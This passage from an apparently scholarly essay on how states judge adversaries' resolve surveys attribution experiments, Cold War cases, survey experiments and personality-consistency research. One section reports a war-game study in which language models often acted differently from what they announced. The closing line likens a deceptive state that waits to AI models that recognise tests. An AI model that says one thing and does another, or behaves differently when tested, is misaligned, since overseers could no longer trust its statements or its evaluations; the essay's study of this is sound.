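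Only some of these excuses are situational in Mercer's sense. If a hostile state's new foreign minister makes a generous offer, an observer may attribute it entirely to the minister's decent character and still think the state is as dangerous as ever. The observer has explained a welcome act by disposition, but the disposition is the minister's, so the state's reputation does not improve.

Pettigrew's argument draws partly on a 1976 experiment by Birt Duncan. White American students watched a discussion that ended with one man giving another an ambiguous shove. When a black man shoved a white man, 75 per cent classified the shove as violent, compared with 17 per cent when a white man shoved a black man. According to WordDisk's *Ultimate attribution error*, the students also tended to attribute the shove to the man's violent disposition if he was black and to external constraints if he was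 white.

The students in Duncan's experiment disagreed about what had happened, even before they explained why. Governments can do the same when one calls a troop movement an exercise and another calls it preparation for an attack. The experiment included no friendly act, so it cannot show whether the students would have attributed a black man's kindness to his circumstances.

Two years earlier, Donald Taylor and Vaishna Jaggi had asked 30 Hindu office clerks in southern India to imagine both good and bad treatment by Hindus and Muslims, such as a shopkeeper being generous or cheating them. The clerks tended to explain Hindus' good acts and Muslims' bad ones by character, and Hindus' bad acts and Muslims' good ones by circumstances. Mercer expects observers to explain an adversary's acts the way the clerks explained Muslims' acts. But he expects them to explain an ally's welcome acts, such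 as firmness, by circumstances and its unwelcome ones by character, which is the reverse of how the clerks explained fellow Hindus' acts.

But when Miles Hewstone and Colleen Ward tried a similar experiment with Malay and Chinese students in Malaysia, only the Malays favoured their own group in this way. Hewstone's 1990 review of 19 studies found limited support for Pettigrew's claim. People were more likely to attribute good acts to character when their own group did them, and bad acts to character when another group did. They also explained away the other group's successes as luck, effort or an easy task.

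In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Robert Jervis warned that states are not individuals and that scholars should apply findings from psychology to organisations only with great care. His warning applies to all these experiments. A clerk imagining a shopkeeper judges alone, whereas officials in a foreign ministry can dispute one another's judgments, as Crowe and Sanderson did in 1907.

### Israelis, Arabs and the Gulf War

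Studies of people involved in a real conflict avoid part of this problem. *International Conflict and the Problem of Attribution* (Rosenberg and Wolfsfeld 1977) examined how people with various connections to Israel or to the Arab nations explained events in the Middle East. It used the results to test a model of how policy makers explain the actions of nations in conflict. The design is well suited to testing Mercer's theory because when one side welcomes an act, the other usually resents it. If people's explanations depend on what they wish for, the two sides should explain the same act in opposite ways.

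Daniel Heradstveit interviewed members of Arab and Israeli political elites, whose views were more likely to affect policy. In *The Arab-Israeli conflict* (Heradstveit, 1979), he describes much the same pattern on both sides. Each tended to see the opponent's hostile acts as proof of its character and its friendlier acts as a response to circumstances. This is some of the best support for Mercer's premise, because the people interviewed were judging an adversary they might have to fight.

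A later study, Heradstveit and Bonham's *Attribution Theory and Arab Images of the Gulf War* (1996), had more mixed results. It reports long interviews with Arab elites after the 1991 war, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Overall, the explanations fitted the theory, but Egyptians' explanations of Iraq's behaviour did not fully fit, and neither did Moroccans' and Tunisians' explanations of the coalition's.

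Egypt had sent troops to fight Iraq, so its elites should have been among the readiest to blame Iraq's character. They also belonged to a fellow Arab country and knew Iraq well. Heradstveit and Bonham suggest that complex political situations differ from the simple social ones in experiments, that it can be hard to tell actors from observers, and that cultures differ in how people talk about causes. All three suggestions seem plausible. Mercer's theory is supposed to predict how a particular government will explain a particular act, and they make that harder.

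Knowing how observers explain an adversary's conduct might not be enough to tell what they expect next. Bizman and Hoffman (1993), in *Expectations, Emotions, and Preferred Responses Regarding the Arab-Israeli Conflict*, asked Israeli Jews what caused the conflict and how they thought it would develop. Their expectations that it would continue or escalate were related to how stable they thought the causes were. Their emotions, including guilt, pride and anger towards Arabs, were related to whether they thought the causes lay in Israel.

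Mercer's second step, from explanation to prediction, is weaker if this holds more generally. Mercer treats disposition as a lasting cause and situation as a passing one, but observers need not. An observer who attributes a retreat to circumstances may expect another because the circumstances look permanent, while one who attributes it to a nervous president may expect firmness after the next election.

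### Dulles and the Soviet Union

John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, is the standard example of a leader who could not be reassured. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, assumed that leaders act on their image of another state, which may be inaccurate. He coded nearly 3,600 judgements about the Soviet Union in Dulles's public statements, covering how hostile, strong and successful Dulles thought it was, and how good or bad he thought it in general.

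When Dulles thought Soviet policy had become less hostile, he also tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful, but his general opinion of it hardly changed. Scholars later called this an "inherent bad faith" model, in which the observer treats an adversary's friendly acts as signs of weakness or as tricks.

In May 1956, the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1,200,000 men within a year. TIME's *Fat Man's Challenge* gives a British estimate that this might be a third of Soviet uniformed manpower, and calls the Western response confused and contradictory. A press commentary reproduced by Taiwan Today held that the Soviet goal of world domination had not changed and that Moscow was cutting troops because it needed the men to build new weapons and strengthen its economy. It cited with approval Dulles's remark that he would rather have the Russians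 doing guard duty.

If Dulles welcomed the cut in the Soviet army and attributed it to Soviet needs, his explanation fits Mercer's theory. The explanation was also reasonable, because the Soviet Union was short of labour after its losses in the Second World War and nuclear weapons had made a huge army less necessary. An expansionist state in that position might well have made the same cut.

The other half of the "bad faith" model fits Mercer's theory less well. An observer who dismisses a friendly act as a trick is explaining it by the adversary's deceitful character, and Mercer does not expect observers to explain acts they wanted in that way. He could reply that Dulles did not want Soviet friendliness, which made it harder to persuade allies to rearm. One part of Ullrich (2014), *American Perceptions of Destalinisation and Leadership Change in the Soviet Union, 1953-56*, is titled "Destalinisation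 as a Source of Increased Danger". The reply may be correct, but it needs separate evidence of what Dulles wanted.

Dulles also had a political reason to explain Soviet concessions by pressure, since the pressure was his own policy. *The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* examines his public statements on the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death, on disarmament and on his willingness to go to the brink of war. It finds that he persistently tended to credit good outcomes to his own efforts and blame bad ones on factors beyond his control. Holsti's evidence also consists of public statements, and a secretary of state might say such things to Congress without entirely believing them.

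Ullrich, working from archives, agrees that most American policymakers rejected signs of Soviet change for three years after Stalin died in March 1953, chiefly because they still saw the new leaders as Stalinists. But he finds that both President Eisenhower and Dulles had abandoned this view by the end of 1956. The turning point was the Soviet Communist Party's congress that February, where Khrushchev denounced Stalin in a closed session.

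Khrushchev's speech was better evidence than the troop cut. A loyal Stalinist might shrink the army to save money, but would hardly attack Stalin before the party's own delegates, at some risk to his authority across Eastern Europe. The new view also survived the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising that November. An observer who always attributed hostile acts to an unchanging character could have used the suppression to justify returning to the old view. Still, Eisenhower and Dulles could decide that Soviet leaders were no longer Stalinists while continuing to regard them as adversaries.

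It is unclear how far the case of Dulles generalises. Herrmann and Fischerkeller (1995), in *Beyond the enemy image and spiral model*, argue that psychological studies of foreign policy rely too heavily on ideas specific to the Cold War, particularly the image of the enemy. They propose four other images that one state may have of another, and apply them to relations across the Persian Gulf between 1977 and 1990.

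### Militants who concluded that superpowers were weak

Mercer predicts that an adversary that welcomes a state's retreat will not conclude from it that the state lacks resolve. In *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation*, Shannon and Dennis (2007) studied how militant Islamists perceived American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world from the 1980s onwards, and they argue that the militants did draw this conclusion from retreats they welcomed.

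In his 1996 declaration of war against the United States, Osama bin Laden mocked the Americans for leaving Lebanon after the 1983 bombing of their marines and Somalia after losing soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993. He took both withdrawals as proof of weakness. Veterans of the war in Afghanistan had likewise seen the Soviet army go home in 1989. The militants had wanted all three retreats, and bin Laden used them to predict how the United States would behave elsewhere.

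Shannon and Dennis accept that wishes bias explanations, but think the bias works differently. Militants wanted to believe that their enemies were weak, so they attributed retreats to their enemies' character and found reasons to discount displays of firmness. A superpower therefore gained no reputation for resolve by fighting, so Shannon and Dennis share Mercer's view that wars for reputation are futile.

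Their argument for that conclusion makes retreat look more dangerous than Mercer's theory does. If an enemy will think a state weak whatever it does, the state gains nothing by fighting on, but if the enemy becomes bolder after each withdrawal, leaving harms the state. The safest policy might be to avoid interventions that are likely to end in withdrawal, though this helps a government only before it sends troops.

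Bin Laden was also trying to recruit young men, and telling them that the United States would run after a few deaths was useful to him whether or not he believed it, so his public words are weaker evidence than private ones would be. But Saddam Hussein also concluded from Lebanon that the United States was weak, and Hitler concluded from Munich that British and French leaders were. All three were looking for a reason to think that a stronger enemy would not fight. Acheson, Dulles and Crowe were defending an existing position and worried more about missing a threat. Perhaps observers who hope to attack look for weakness in an adversary's character, while those who fear attack look for aggression. This is a guess from a handful of famous cases, but it would explain some of the conflict between Mercer's examples and his critics'.

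### Why hostile acts may be better evidence

The asymmetry Mercer describes might be sound reasoning. Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer (1979), in *A Schematic Model of Dispositional Attribution in Interpersonal Perception*, proposed that people expect different traits to restrict behaviour in different ways. An honest person seldom steals, but even a thief pays for most things, so one theft reveals more than one purchase. For ability, success reveals more than failure, because a strong chess player sometimes loses to a weak one through carelessness, but a weak player seldom beats a strong one. John Skowronski and Donal Carlston later found in experiments that people do give more weight to immoral acts than to moral ones, and to successes than to failures.

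Even an unprejudiced observer would treat some acts as stronger evidence than others. Expansionist states spend most days at peace with their neighbours, just as dishonest people tell the truth most of the time, so a peaceful day is weak evidence about a state's aims, while an unprovoked invasion is strong evidence. Resolve is more like ability. A resolute state may still retreat, but an irresolute one is unlikely to stand firm under a serious threat, so firmness reveals more than retreat does.

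Deception adds to the difference. An expansionist may hold back to lull its neighbours, whereas a security-seeker has little reason to feign aggression, apart from the occasional bluff to frighten off an attacker. At the border post in calm conditions, a seizure counted 4 to 1 for expansionism and restraint 4 to 1 against it. Suppose the expansionist forgoes half of its seizures to appear harmless, cutting the probability that it takes the post from 0.8 to 0.4, while the security-seeker's probability stays at 0.2. A seizure then counts 2 to 1 for expansionism, but restraint (0.6 against 0.8) counts only 1.33 to 1 against it. If the neighbour initially puts the probability that the state is expansionist at 0.30, a seizure raises it to 0.46 and restraint lowers it to 0.24.

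Deception makes both hostile acts and restraint weaker evidence of an adversary's disposition, though it weakens restraint more. An expansionist state that disguises its aims also behaves less aggressively, so hostile acts distinguish it less clearly from other states. It is reasonable to suspect deceit, but the possibility of deceit is not a reason to trust hostile acts completely.

### Telling inference from prejudice

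Under Bayes' rule, if a seizure would raise the neighbour's belief that its adversary is hostile, restraint must lower that belief at least slightly. This is because the two possible resulting beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the belief the neighbour started with. An observer who becomes more suspicious after every hostile act but never less suspicious after a friendly one is therefore reasoning badly, whatever the adversary is really like.

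To apply this to Dulles, someone would have had to ask him early in 1956 what he would conclude if the Soviet army stayed at full strength. If he had said that it would confirm his view of Soviet aims, the cut should have reassured him, though perhaps only very slightly. On the figures above, an observer who is 95 per cent sure that a state is expansionist should still be 93 per cent sure after one act of restraint, a change too small for a scholar coding speeches to notice.

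A series of friendly acts should have a more noticeable effect. Five would lower the same observer's belief to 0.82 and ten to 0.52, if each were independent evidence. But they may not be independent, since one patient plan of deception could produce all ten. An observer who believes this should be able to name an act that would harm a deceiver's interests too much for him to perform it, and should change his mind if it happens. By Ullrich's account, Eisenhower and Dulles eventually passed this test, though historians can still argue that the evidence was sufficient before 1956. Whether it was depends partly on what Soviet aims were. Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* makes a similar point about scholars who blamed the Cold War on mutual misunderstanding. Their analysis seemed to him largely a product of their assumption that the Soviet Union was basically content with the status quo.

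Comparing observers on opposite sides does not isolate the effect of what they want. An Israeli and an Egyptian who explain the same raid differently may want different things, but they also start with different beliefs and have different information. A better comparison would keep the information the same and change only what the observer wants. If a government's plans change so that it now hopes its rival will stand firm, Mercer expects it to start attributing the rival's firmness to circumstances. A government that weighed the evidence soundly would have no reason to change its explanation.

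Observers may also explain a concession differently depending on whether a state made it for a reward or under threat. Greitemeyer and Weiner's *Asymmetrical Attributions for Approach Versus Avoidance Behavior* reports an experiment in which participants read about a teaching assistant who agreed to do something wrong, either for a promised reward or under threat of punishment. They held the assistant more responsible for complying when there was a reward, and a second experiment with different stories and incentives gave the same result. People apparently discount what someone does under threat even when, like these participants, they have nothing to gain from doing so.

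Most of the concessions Mercer studied followed threats. If the neighbour instead paid for the return of its border post, it would get the same welcome result, so Mercer would expect it to explain the concession by the situation, just as if it had mobilised. But if Greitemeyer and Weiner's result carries over to governments, the neighbour would think the sale revealed more about what the other state is like than a concession under threat would, and might conclude that the other state never cared much about the post.

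## What observers weigh when record, power and stakes are varied separately

Archives seldom show whether a government was responding to an adversary's record, its power or its interests, because the three usually change together. Suppose the state refuses to return the border post, the neighbour backs off, and a year later the neighbour's ministers are warier of the state. The state now has a record of firmness, but it also still holds the high ground and has shown that it cares about the valley. If one of those ministers writes that the state would fight, Press can attribute that belief to the high ground, while his critics can attribute it to last year's refusal.

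Even in the case of Berlin, where power and record moved in opposite directions, historians cannot compare Khrushchev with a leader who had the same missiles and had carried out his threats. Experimenters can create such a comparison by describing a dispute to many people and randomly choosing which details each person reads. On average, those who read that a country backed down last time will have read about the same armies and stakes as everyone else, so a difference in their forecasts must come from the record.

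### Countries with random features

*How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo 2019) reports a conjoint experiment on how members of the American public judge a country's resolve. A conjoint experiment varies many features of a case independently. *Resolve in international politics* (Kertzer 2019) lists the features. A country had high or low military capabilities and high or low stakes in the dispute. It was a democracy, a dictatorship or something in between, and an ally or adversary of the United States. So far it had done nothing, made a public threat or mobilised troops. In a previous crisis it had stood firm or backed down, under the same leader or a different one.

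Respondents, whom Kertzer and colleagues call "intuitive deterrence theorists", relied heavily on capabilities, stakes, current signals and past actions. Kertzer charts the average effects on a scale marked from −20 to +20 percentage points, so no single feature came close to deciding the judgement.

Press's two variables, power and stakes, therefore mattered to these respondents, but so did past conduct, which he thinks leaders ignore. The result also casts some doubt on the view that past conduct matters only because it reveals interests, since the record influenced respondents even though they already knew whether the stakes were high or low. However, they may have used the record to judge how high the stakes were, because "high" covers a wide range.

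Respondents also thought democracies were less resolute than autocracies. Some theorists had expected the opposite, because a democratic leader who backs down from a public threat may lose votes. Here respondents were judging a country by its type of government, which can make it seem weak or strong before it has done anything.

The researchers also ran an experiment on 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, 64 per cent of whom had served on its Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee. The legislators agreed with the American public about costly signals and democracies, which is evidence that politicians and voters reason alike on those points. That agreement does not extend to past conduct, which is what Press and his critics disagree about.

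### Leaders and countries

Renshon and colleagues tested the effect of past conduct more directly. In August 2014 they recruited 1,804 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. They randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes with B, whether A's present leader had been in charge then, whether that leader had complete control of foreign policy or very little, and whether A was stronger than B, weaker or about equal. This made 24 versions, with about 75 readers each. The readers then estimated how likely A was to back down in the current dispute.

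A second experiment, in February 2015, replaced the anonymous countries with the United States and Iran. Its much longer scenario came from a war game run by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. In it, Iran had walked out of nuclear talks, terrorists it backed had killed American tourists and scientists, and the United States had blockaded the Strait of Hormuz.

| | Countries A and B | United States and Iran |
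|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of standing firm, after backing down before | 35% | 32% |
| Estimated chance of standing firm, after standing firm before | 80% | 66% |
| Effect of the record, in percentage points | 45 | 34 |
| Extra effect if the same leader was in charge and had little influence | 16 | 5 |
| Extra effect if the same leader was in charge and had great influence | 24 | 11 |

In the first experiment, the record had about the same effect whether A was stronger than B, weaker or equal. People who knew the balance of power still used the record, whereas people reasoning as Press describes would have stopped using it.

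Most of the reputation attached to the country rather than its leader. Even when A had a new leader, its record changed the estimates by 35 points, which agrees with the 2015 statistical finding that a leader's departure made no clear difference to later challenges. For Iran, Renshon and colleagues report an effect of 38 points after a change of leader, but this is hard to reconcile with an overall effect of 34 and a larger effect when the leader stayed. A figure near 30 would fit their other results.

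They had predicted that a record would lose more of its effect after a leader left if that leader had more control over policy. This is sensible, because replacing a dictator removes the person who made the decisions, while replacing a figurehead changes little. The results support the prediction, but the extra effect of influence was modest. In the first experiment, the record's effect fell by 16 points even when the departing leader had "very little" control. Readers may not have believed the description, or they may have assumed that other people and policies go when a leader does. Like McArthur's students, they may also have been inclined to look for causes inside a person.

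In the survey experiment in political scientist Danielle Lupton's *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, the state's reputation and its interest in the disputed issue were the only background features that consistently affected how people judged a new leader's resolve. Both worked in combination with what the leader then said and did. A new leader therefore starts with some of the country's record, but can add to it or contradict it.

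These experiments are weaker evidence about why the record matters. The first of Renshon and colleagues' studies varied power but not stakes, and A's earlier disputes had also been with B. A reader who learned that A had stood firm might have inferred, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo would expect, that A cared a great deal about its quarrel with B, without inferring anything about A's character.

The Country A results do not refute Mercer either. Readers had no reason to want anything from Country A, so his theory does not say how they should explain its conduct. Iran is a better case because the readers were Americans judging an adversary. They put Iran's chance of standing firm at 66 per cent if it had stood firm before and 32 per cent if it had backed down. But every reader was given one record or the other, and there was no third group, told nothing of Iran's record, to compare them with.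 If such a group would have said 32 per cent, the retreat taught readers nothing and the whole 34-point difference came from firmness, as Mercer predicts. If it would have said 50 per cent, the retreat lowered the estimate by 18 points and firmness raised it by 16, and Mercer is wrong about these readers.

A record can also work indirectly, through what each side expects the other to believe. If A has stood firm before, B may become more cautious, and A may press harder because it expects this caution. B may foresee that and give way sooner. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* reports a survey experiment on "quasi-elites" which found that states and leaders can both develop strong reputations for resolve, and that such beliefs about beliefs often account for a large part of the effect. This could help explain why leaders worry about their own records while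 paying little attention to their rivals'. A retreat could do harm merely because each side expects the other to draw conclusions from it.

### Who is judging

Two people can read the same record and care about different parts of it. *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (Brutger and Kertzer, 2018) used survey experiments and computer analysis of text to study what the public means by a damaged reputation. Hawks and doves worried equally about reputation, but hawks feared that their country would look inconsistent, while doves feared that it would look belligerent and too ready to intervene. If the country failed to carry out a threat to use force, a hawk could therefore think its reputation had suffered, while a dove could think it had improved.

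Like this study, Don Casler's *Credibility, Organizational Politics, and Crisis Decision Making* (2024) concerns the reputation of one's own country. Casler gave crisis scenarios to over 250 American national security officials and also analysed older surveys of elites. He found that diplomats adjusted their advice to reputation, while military officials looked at the available capabilities.

Casler's experiment does not establish that officials judge adversaries in the same way. If they do, archives may mislead historians in a way that neither Press nor his critics have allowed for. Some of Press's best evidence is the 1938 dispute among German generals about the military balance, but generals can be expected to talk about divisions and fortifications. A historian who spent the same time on ambassadors' telegrams might find much more about Britain and France's past conduct.

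In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon tested two kinds of costly signal on members of the Knesset. One is tying hands, such as making a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon. The other is sinking costs, such as paying to mobilise troops. Both made a country look more resolute to legislators and to the public, but legislators varied a good deal in how credible they found the signals. Their general views on foreign policy explained this variation better than their military or political experience did.

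Governments also tend to judge adversaries in committee. In a large experiment, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes (*Diplomacy by Committee*, 2025) found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed them less when new information arrived. This gives some support to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's argument that a record matters most before a crisis, since a cabinet that forms its view early may hold on to it.

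Experiments about unnamed countries can hardly arouse the feelings people have towards a real rival, which are close to what Mercer has in mind. After China held military exercises around Taiwan in 2022, some foreign observers saw resolve and others saw reluctance to go further. Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, argues that feelings towards a country may shape such judgements, and tests this for China with a survey of 13,051 people in 11 countries.

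### From survey answers to decisions in a crisis

Renshon and colleagues paid respondents 60 cents, plus 40 more if they could answer questions about what they had read. In the first experiment, 82 per cent remembered all four of the details that were varied. Like McArthur's study, these experiments show how people use information they are given, but they are poor evidence of how often leaders would look for it.

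Renshon and colleagues accept that their scenarios may have made the record unusually prominent, and say that the existence and direction of the effect matter more than its size. That is reasonable, but the disagreement with Press is partly about size, because he could be right about most crises even if leaders give the record a little weight.

*Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) varied how much context readers received in a range of political experiments. More detail weakened the effects. The smaller numbers in the Iran experiment are consistent with this. A real crisis has far more detail than any scenario, so the effect on a cabinet could be much smaller than 34 points.

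Using members of the public as respondents may matter less than critics assume. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer 2022) compares 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and the public. Kertzer concludes that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups. This is reassuring about survey samples in general, but it does not replace an experiment that gives leaders an adversary's record.

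Press has argued that leaders reason more carefully when the stakes are high. Renshon and colleagues cite him and infer that leaders would draw even stronger conclusions from an adversary's record than their respondents did, since those conclusions are rational. But Press could instead conclude that careful leaders set the record aside and assess the adversary's military strength. An experiment in which respondents have nothing at stake cannot show which of them is right.

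Leaders may not reason carefully in a crisis. In *Shooting from the Hip*, which includes an experiment under time pressure, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer find that quick, intuitive judgement favours retaliation and the belief that one must stand firm to avoid further challenges, while slower thought tends to favour diplomacy. Survey respondents with time to think may therefore react differently than they would with an hour to decide, and they do not have to send anyone to fight.

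### Language models as observers

Language models can replace human observers in such experiments, and they produce written reasons for every judgement. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each playing the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower. On every turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast its next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

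The models relied heavily on their opponents' records. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced between 72 and 75 per cent of the time, and their opponents rated their immediate credibility as high in just over half of assessments. Gemini did what it had announced half the time, and its opponents rated its immediate credibility as high in 21 per cent of assessments. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's move were off by an average of 85 points on an escalation scale that runs up to 1,000.

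The models were worse at detecting that an opponent's reliability depended on the situation. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels they matched only 27 per cent of the time, and in 70 per cent of cases Claude went further than it had announced. This pattern was in its opponents' record of the game, but according to Payne they failed to adapt to it. An opponent that relied on Claude's average would have overestimated its reliability most when nuclear weapons came into play. Comparing Claude's behaviour across levels of escalation, as in Kelley's test for distinctiveness, would have revealed the difference.

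Deadlines caused similar mistakes. In one game, GPT-5.2 had been restrained for 18 turns, often threatening stronger action than it took. With the deadline near, Gemini cited this habit and its own nuclear superiority, and forecast a conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out nuclear war. The record and the balance of power both suggested restraint, but Gemini gave too little weight to the deadline, which had changed what GPT-5.2 stood to lose by waiting.

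Payne also argues that the models responded less to an opponent's power than to its willingness to use it. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had more nuclear strength than its rivals, 57 per cent against 43, but lost every game against a different model. He thinks its opponents had learned that it would hold back. They may well have, but a player that holds back while the other side takes territory is likely to lose even if its opponent doesn't expect it to hold back.

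The written reasons that Payne quotes do not follow Mercer's pattern. When GPT-5.2 failed to carry out a nuclear threat, Claude took this as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking", whereas Mercer would expect Claude to attribute such a welcome act to circumstances. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude considered that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a coming attack, which is a situational explanation of unwelcome acts. GPT-5.2 did attribute Claude's habit of exceeding its announcements to a trait, poor self-calibration, but an even-handed observer might do the same. Payne chose these few quotations to illustrate a long tournament, so they cannot show how often the models reasoned in each way.

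The tournament does not show whether models interpret hostile and conciliatory moves differently, partly because they saw almost no conciliatory ones. The game offered eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest move anyone made was a return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Models could still interpret lapsed threats and lulls in the violence.

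The game's memory rule is a further difficulty, because older moves faded from a model's memory unless the opponent had gone far beyond its stated intentions. The record therefore kept cases where an opponent broke its word by attacking, but not cases where it did so by holding back. A model could reason fairly from this record and still overestimate its opponent's aggression.

The instructions also assigned personalities to some of the leaders. When GPT-5.2 called Gemini erratic on the third turn of one game, it cited the personality that the game had given the opposing leader. That view came at least partly from the instructions, although Payne writes that the models' views of one another emerged organically. He also mentions Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China and found that the models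 failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents.

The design that Kertzer and colleagues used on people would work for models too. A researcher could give a model many short briefings, randomly varying the opponent's record, forces and stakes and leaving the record out of some. To test Mercer's claim, the researcher would also have to vary whether the model's own side wanted the opponent to stand firm or give way.

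## Whether conduct is consistent and candid enough to predict from

The people in Renshon and colleagues' experiments used a country's record to forecast its next move. This is justified only if the country's conduct is consistent enough for one act to help predict another. The conduct must also be candid, because a dangerous state that acts harmless until it is ready will have a reassuring record. Psychologists have measured consistency in individuals since the 1920s, and in 1982 economists worked out how an actor behaves when it knows that others are drawing conclusions from its conduct.

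### How far one act predicts another

In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published a study of honesty in schoolchildren. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *12.6 The Social–Cognitive Approach*, knowing that a child had cheated on a test was almost no help in predicting whether the child would steal money. A year later Theodore Newcomb reported on 51 boys whose sociability he had recorded daily in 21 situations at a summer camp. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) gives the average correlation between one situation and another as about 0.14, on a scale where 0 means that a boy's behaviour in one situation was no guide to his behaviour in another and 1 means that it was a perfect guide.

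Walter Mischel had gathered many such findings in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, which most personality psychologists took as an attack on their field. The book is best known for a "personality coefficient" of 0.2 to 0.3. In the passage that Funder (2009) quotes in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, this is the correlation between people's questionnaire answers and what they do, though it is often described as the correlation between one act and another. Funder adds that correlations of this size are comparable to the effects in some of the best-known experiments on the power of situations. An observer who ignored character and studied only the situation might therefore predict no better.

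Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that single acts are a noisy measure and averages over many occasions are much more stable. Both men had a point, as some arithmetic shows.

Suppose that any two of an actor's acts correlate at 0.3, which is generous compared with Newcomb's 0.14. This would happen if a lasting disposition accounted for 0.3 of the variation in each act and circumstances for the other 0.7. In an average of ten acts, the circumstances largely cancel out, and their contribution falls to a tenth of 0.7, or 0.07. The disposition then accounts for 0.3 / 0.37, or 0.81, of the variation in the average, which is also the correlation between the average of ten acts and the average of ten others.

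The next act depends partly on its own circumstances, which don't average out over a single act. Its correlation with the ten-act average is 0.3 / √0.37, or 0.49. Even an endless record, which would measure the disposition perfectly, would correlate with the next act at only √0.3, or 0.55.

| Acts in the record | Correlation with an equally long record | Correlation with the next single act | Correlation with the next single act, using Newcomb's 0.14 |
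|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Funder cites a conversion in which a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 corresponds to answering an either-or question correctly 65 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By the same conversion, an observer who has seen one act would be right 65 per cent of the time, one who has seen ten acts 75 per cent, and one with an unlimited record 77 per cent.

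A long record therefore describes an actor better than it predicts what the actor will do in one crisis. A foreign ministry may know that one neighbour is generally more aggressive than another and still have little idea whether it will fight this month. A government needs the general description when it decides how large an army to keep for the next twenty years. A minister facing an ultimatum needs to predict a single act, so, like the leaders Press studied, he has good reason to look closely at troops and stakes.

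### Close parallels

Averaging treats the effect of situations as noise, and Mischel thought this threw away useful information. He and his colleagues observed children at another summer camp, many of whom had problems with aggression. A child's aggression when other children teased him did not strongly predict his aggression when an adult warned him. In a separate study, however, college students behaved consistently over time in closely similar situations. Mischel describes two people who are equally aggressive on average, one towards people he has power over and the other towards people with power over him. Anyone who had to deal with them would want to know which was which, and their averages would not show it.

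If a state bullies small neighbours but is courteous to great powers, judging it by its average conduct will lead a great power to overestimate the threat and a small neighbour to underestimate it.

An adversary's conduct in one closely similar dispute may predict its next act better than a long record from assorted disputes. If acts in very similar disputes correlate at 0.6, one such act predicts the next better than even an endless record of acts that correlate at 0.3. This fits Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding that territorial retreats affected later territorial challenges much more than other retreats did.

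Funder has two objections to narrowing the comparison. First, narrower categories predict better but explain less. At the extreme, an observer says only that a man dominates business meetings because he tends to dominate business meetings. Second, people's patterns of behavior across situations seem to be less stable than their general dispositions. In one analysis Funder cites, estimates of stability were around 0.80 for general dispositions and about 0.30 for these patterns.

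A government must also decide which past situations are comparable, and the Argentines had trouble with this when they compared the Falklands with Britain's other colonial disputes. According to Mischel, a person behaves similarly in situations that mean the same thing to that person, so the comparison must reflect how the adversary sees the situations. Observers also cannot watch a state in 21 situations, as researchers could watch people at a camp, and after a change of government they may be watching a different actor.

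### An expansionist that waits

Averaging a state's conduct over many cases removes the effect of accidental circumstances but not of deceit, because a state that is hiding its aims misleads observers in the same direction every time.

Suppose an expansionist can seize a border post now and gain 1. If it waits, it has probability p of getting a chance to take a whole valley, worth 3. Seizing the post would alert the neighbour and end that chance. Waiting is worth 3p on average, so the expansionist waits whenever p is greater than one third. For simplicity, we assume a security-seeker never takes the post.

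If p is 0.5, waiting is worth 1.5 and both types leave the post alone, so restraint has a likelihood ratio of 1. A neighbour that began with a 0.30 probability that the state is an expansionist should keep that estimate after ten years of restraint. If p is 0.2, waiting is worth only 0.6 and an expansionist would seize the post at once, so a single act of restraint shows that the state is not an expansionist.

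The neighbour may not know how good the expansionist thinks its later chances are. If the neighbour thinks that half of all expansionists would wait, the first act of restraint lowers its belief that the adversary is expansionist from 0.30 to 0.15 / 0.85, or 0.18. A second act doesn't change that belief, because the only expansionists that haven't already seized the post are the patient ones. The belief stays at 0.18 however long the restraint continues, unless the expansionist's prospects change. With averaging, by contrast, every further act adds a little evidence.

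The neighbour could learn more by changing what the state has to gain. If it fortifies the valley and p falls to 0.2, an expansionist has no reason to wait and takes the post. If it leaves something worth 2 unguarded, an expansionist holds back only when p is above two thirds. Both changes give the neighbour better evidence by making an immediate seizure more attractive than waiting, but the neighbour loses whatever an expansionist takes. People who test AI models have a related difficulty when a model can recognise a test.

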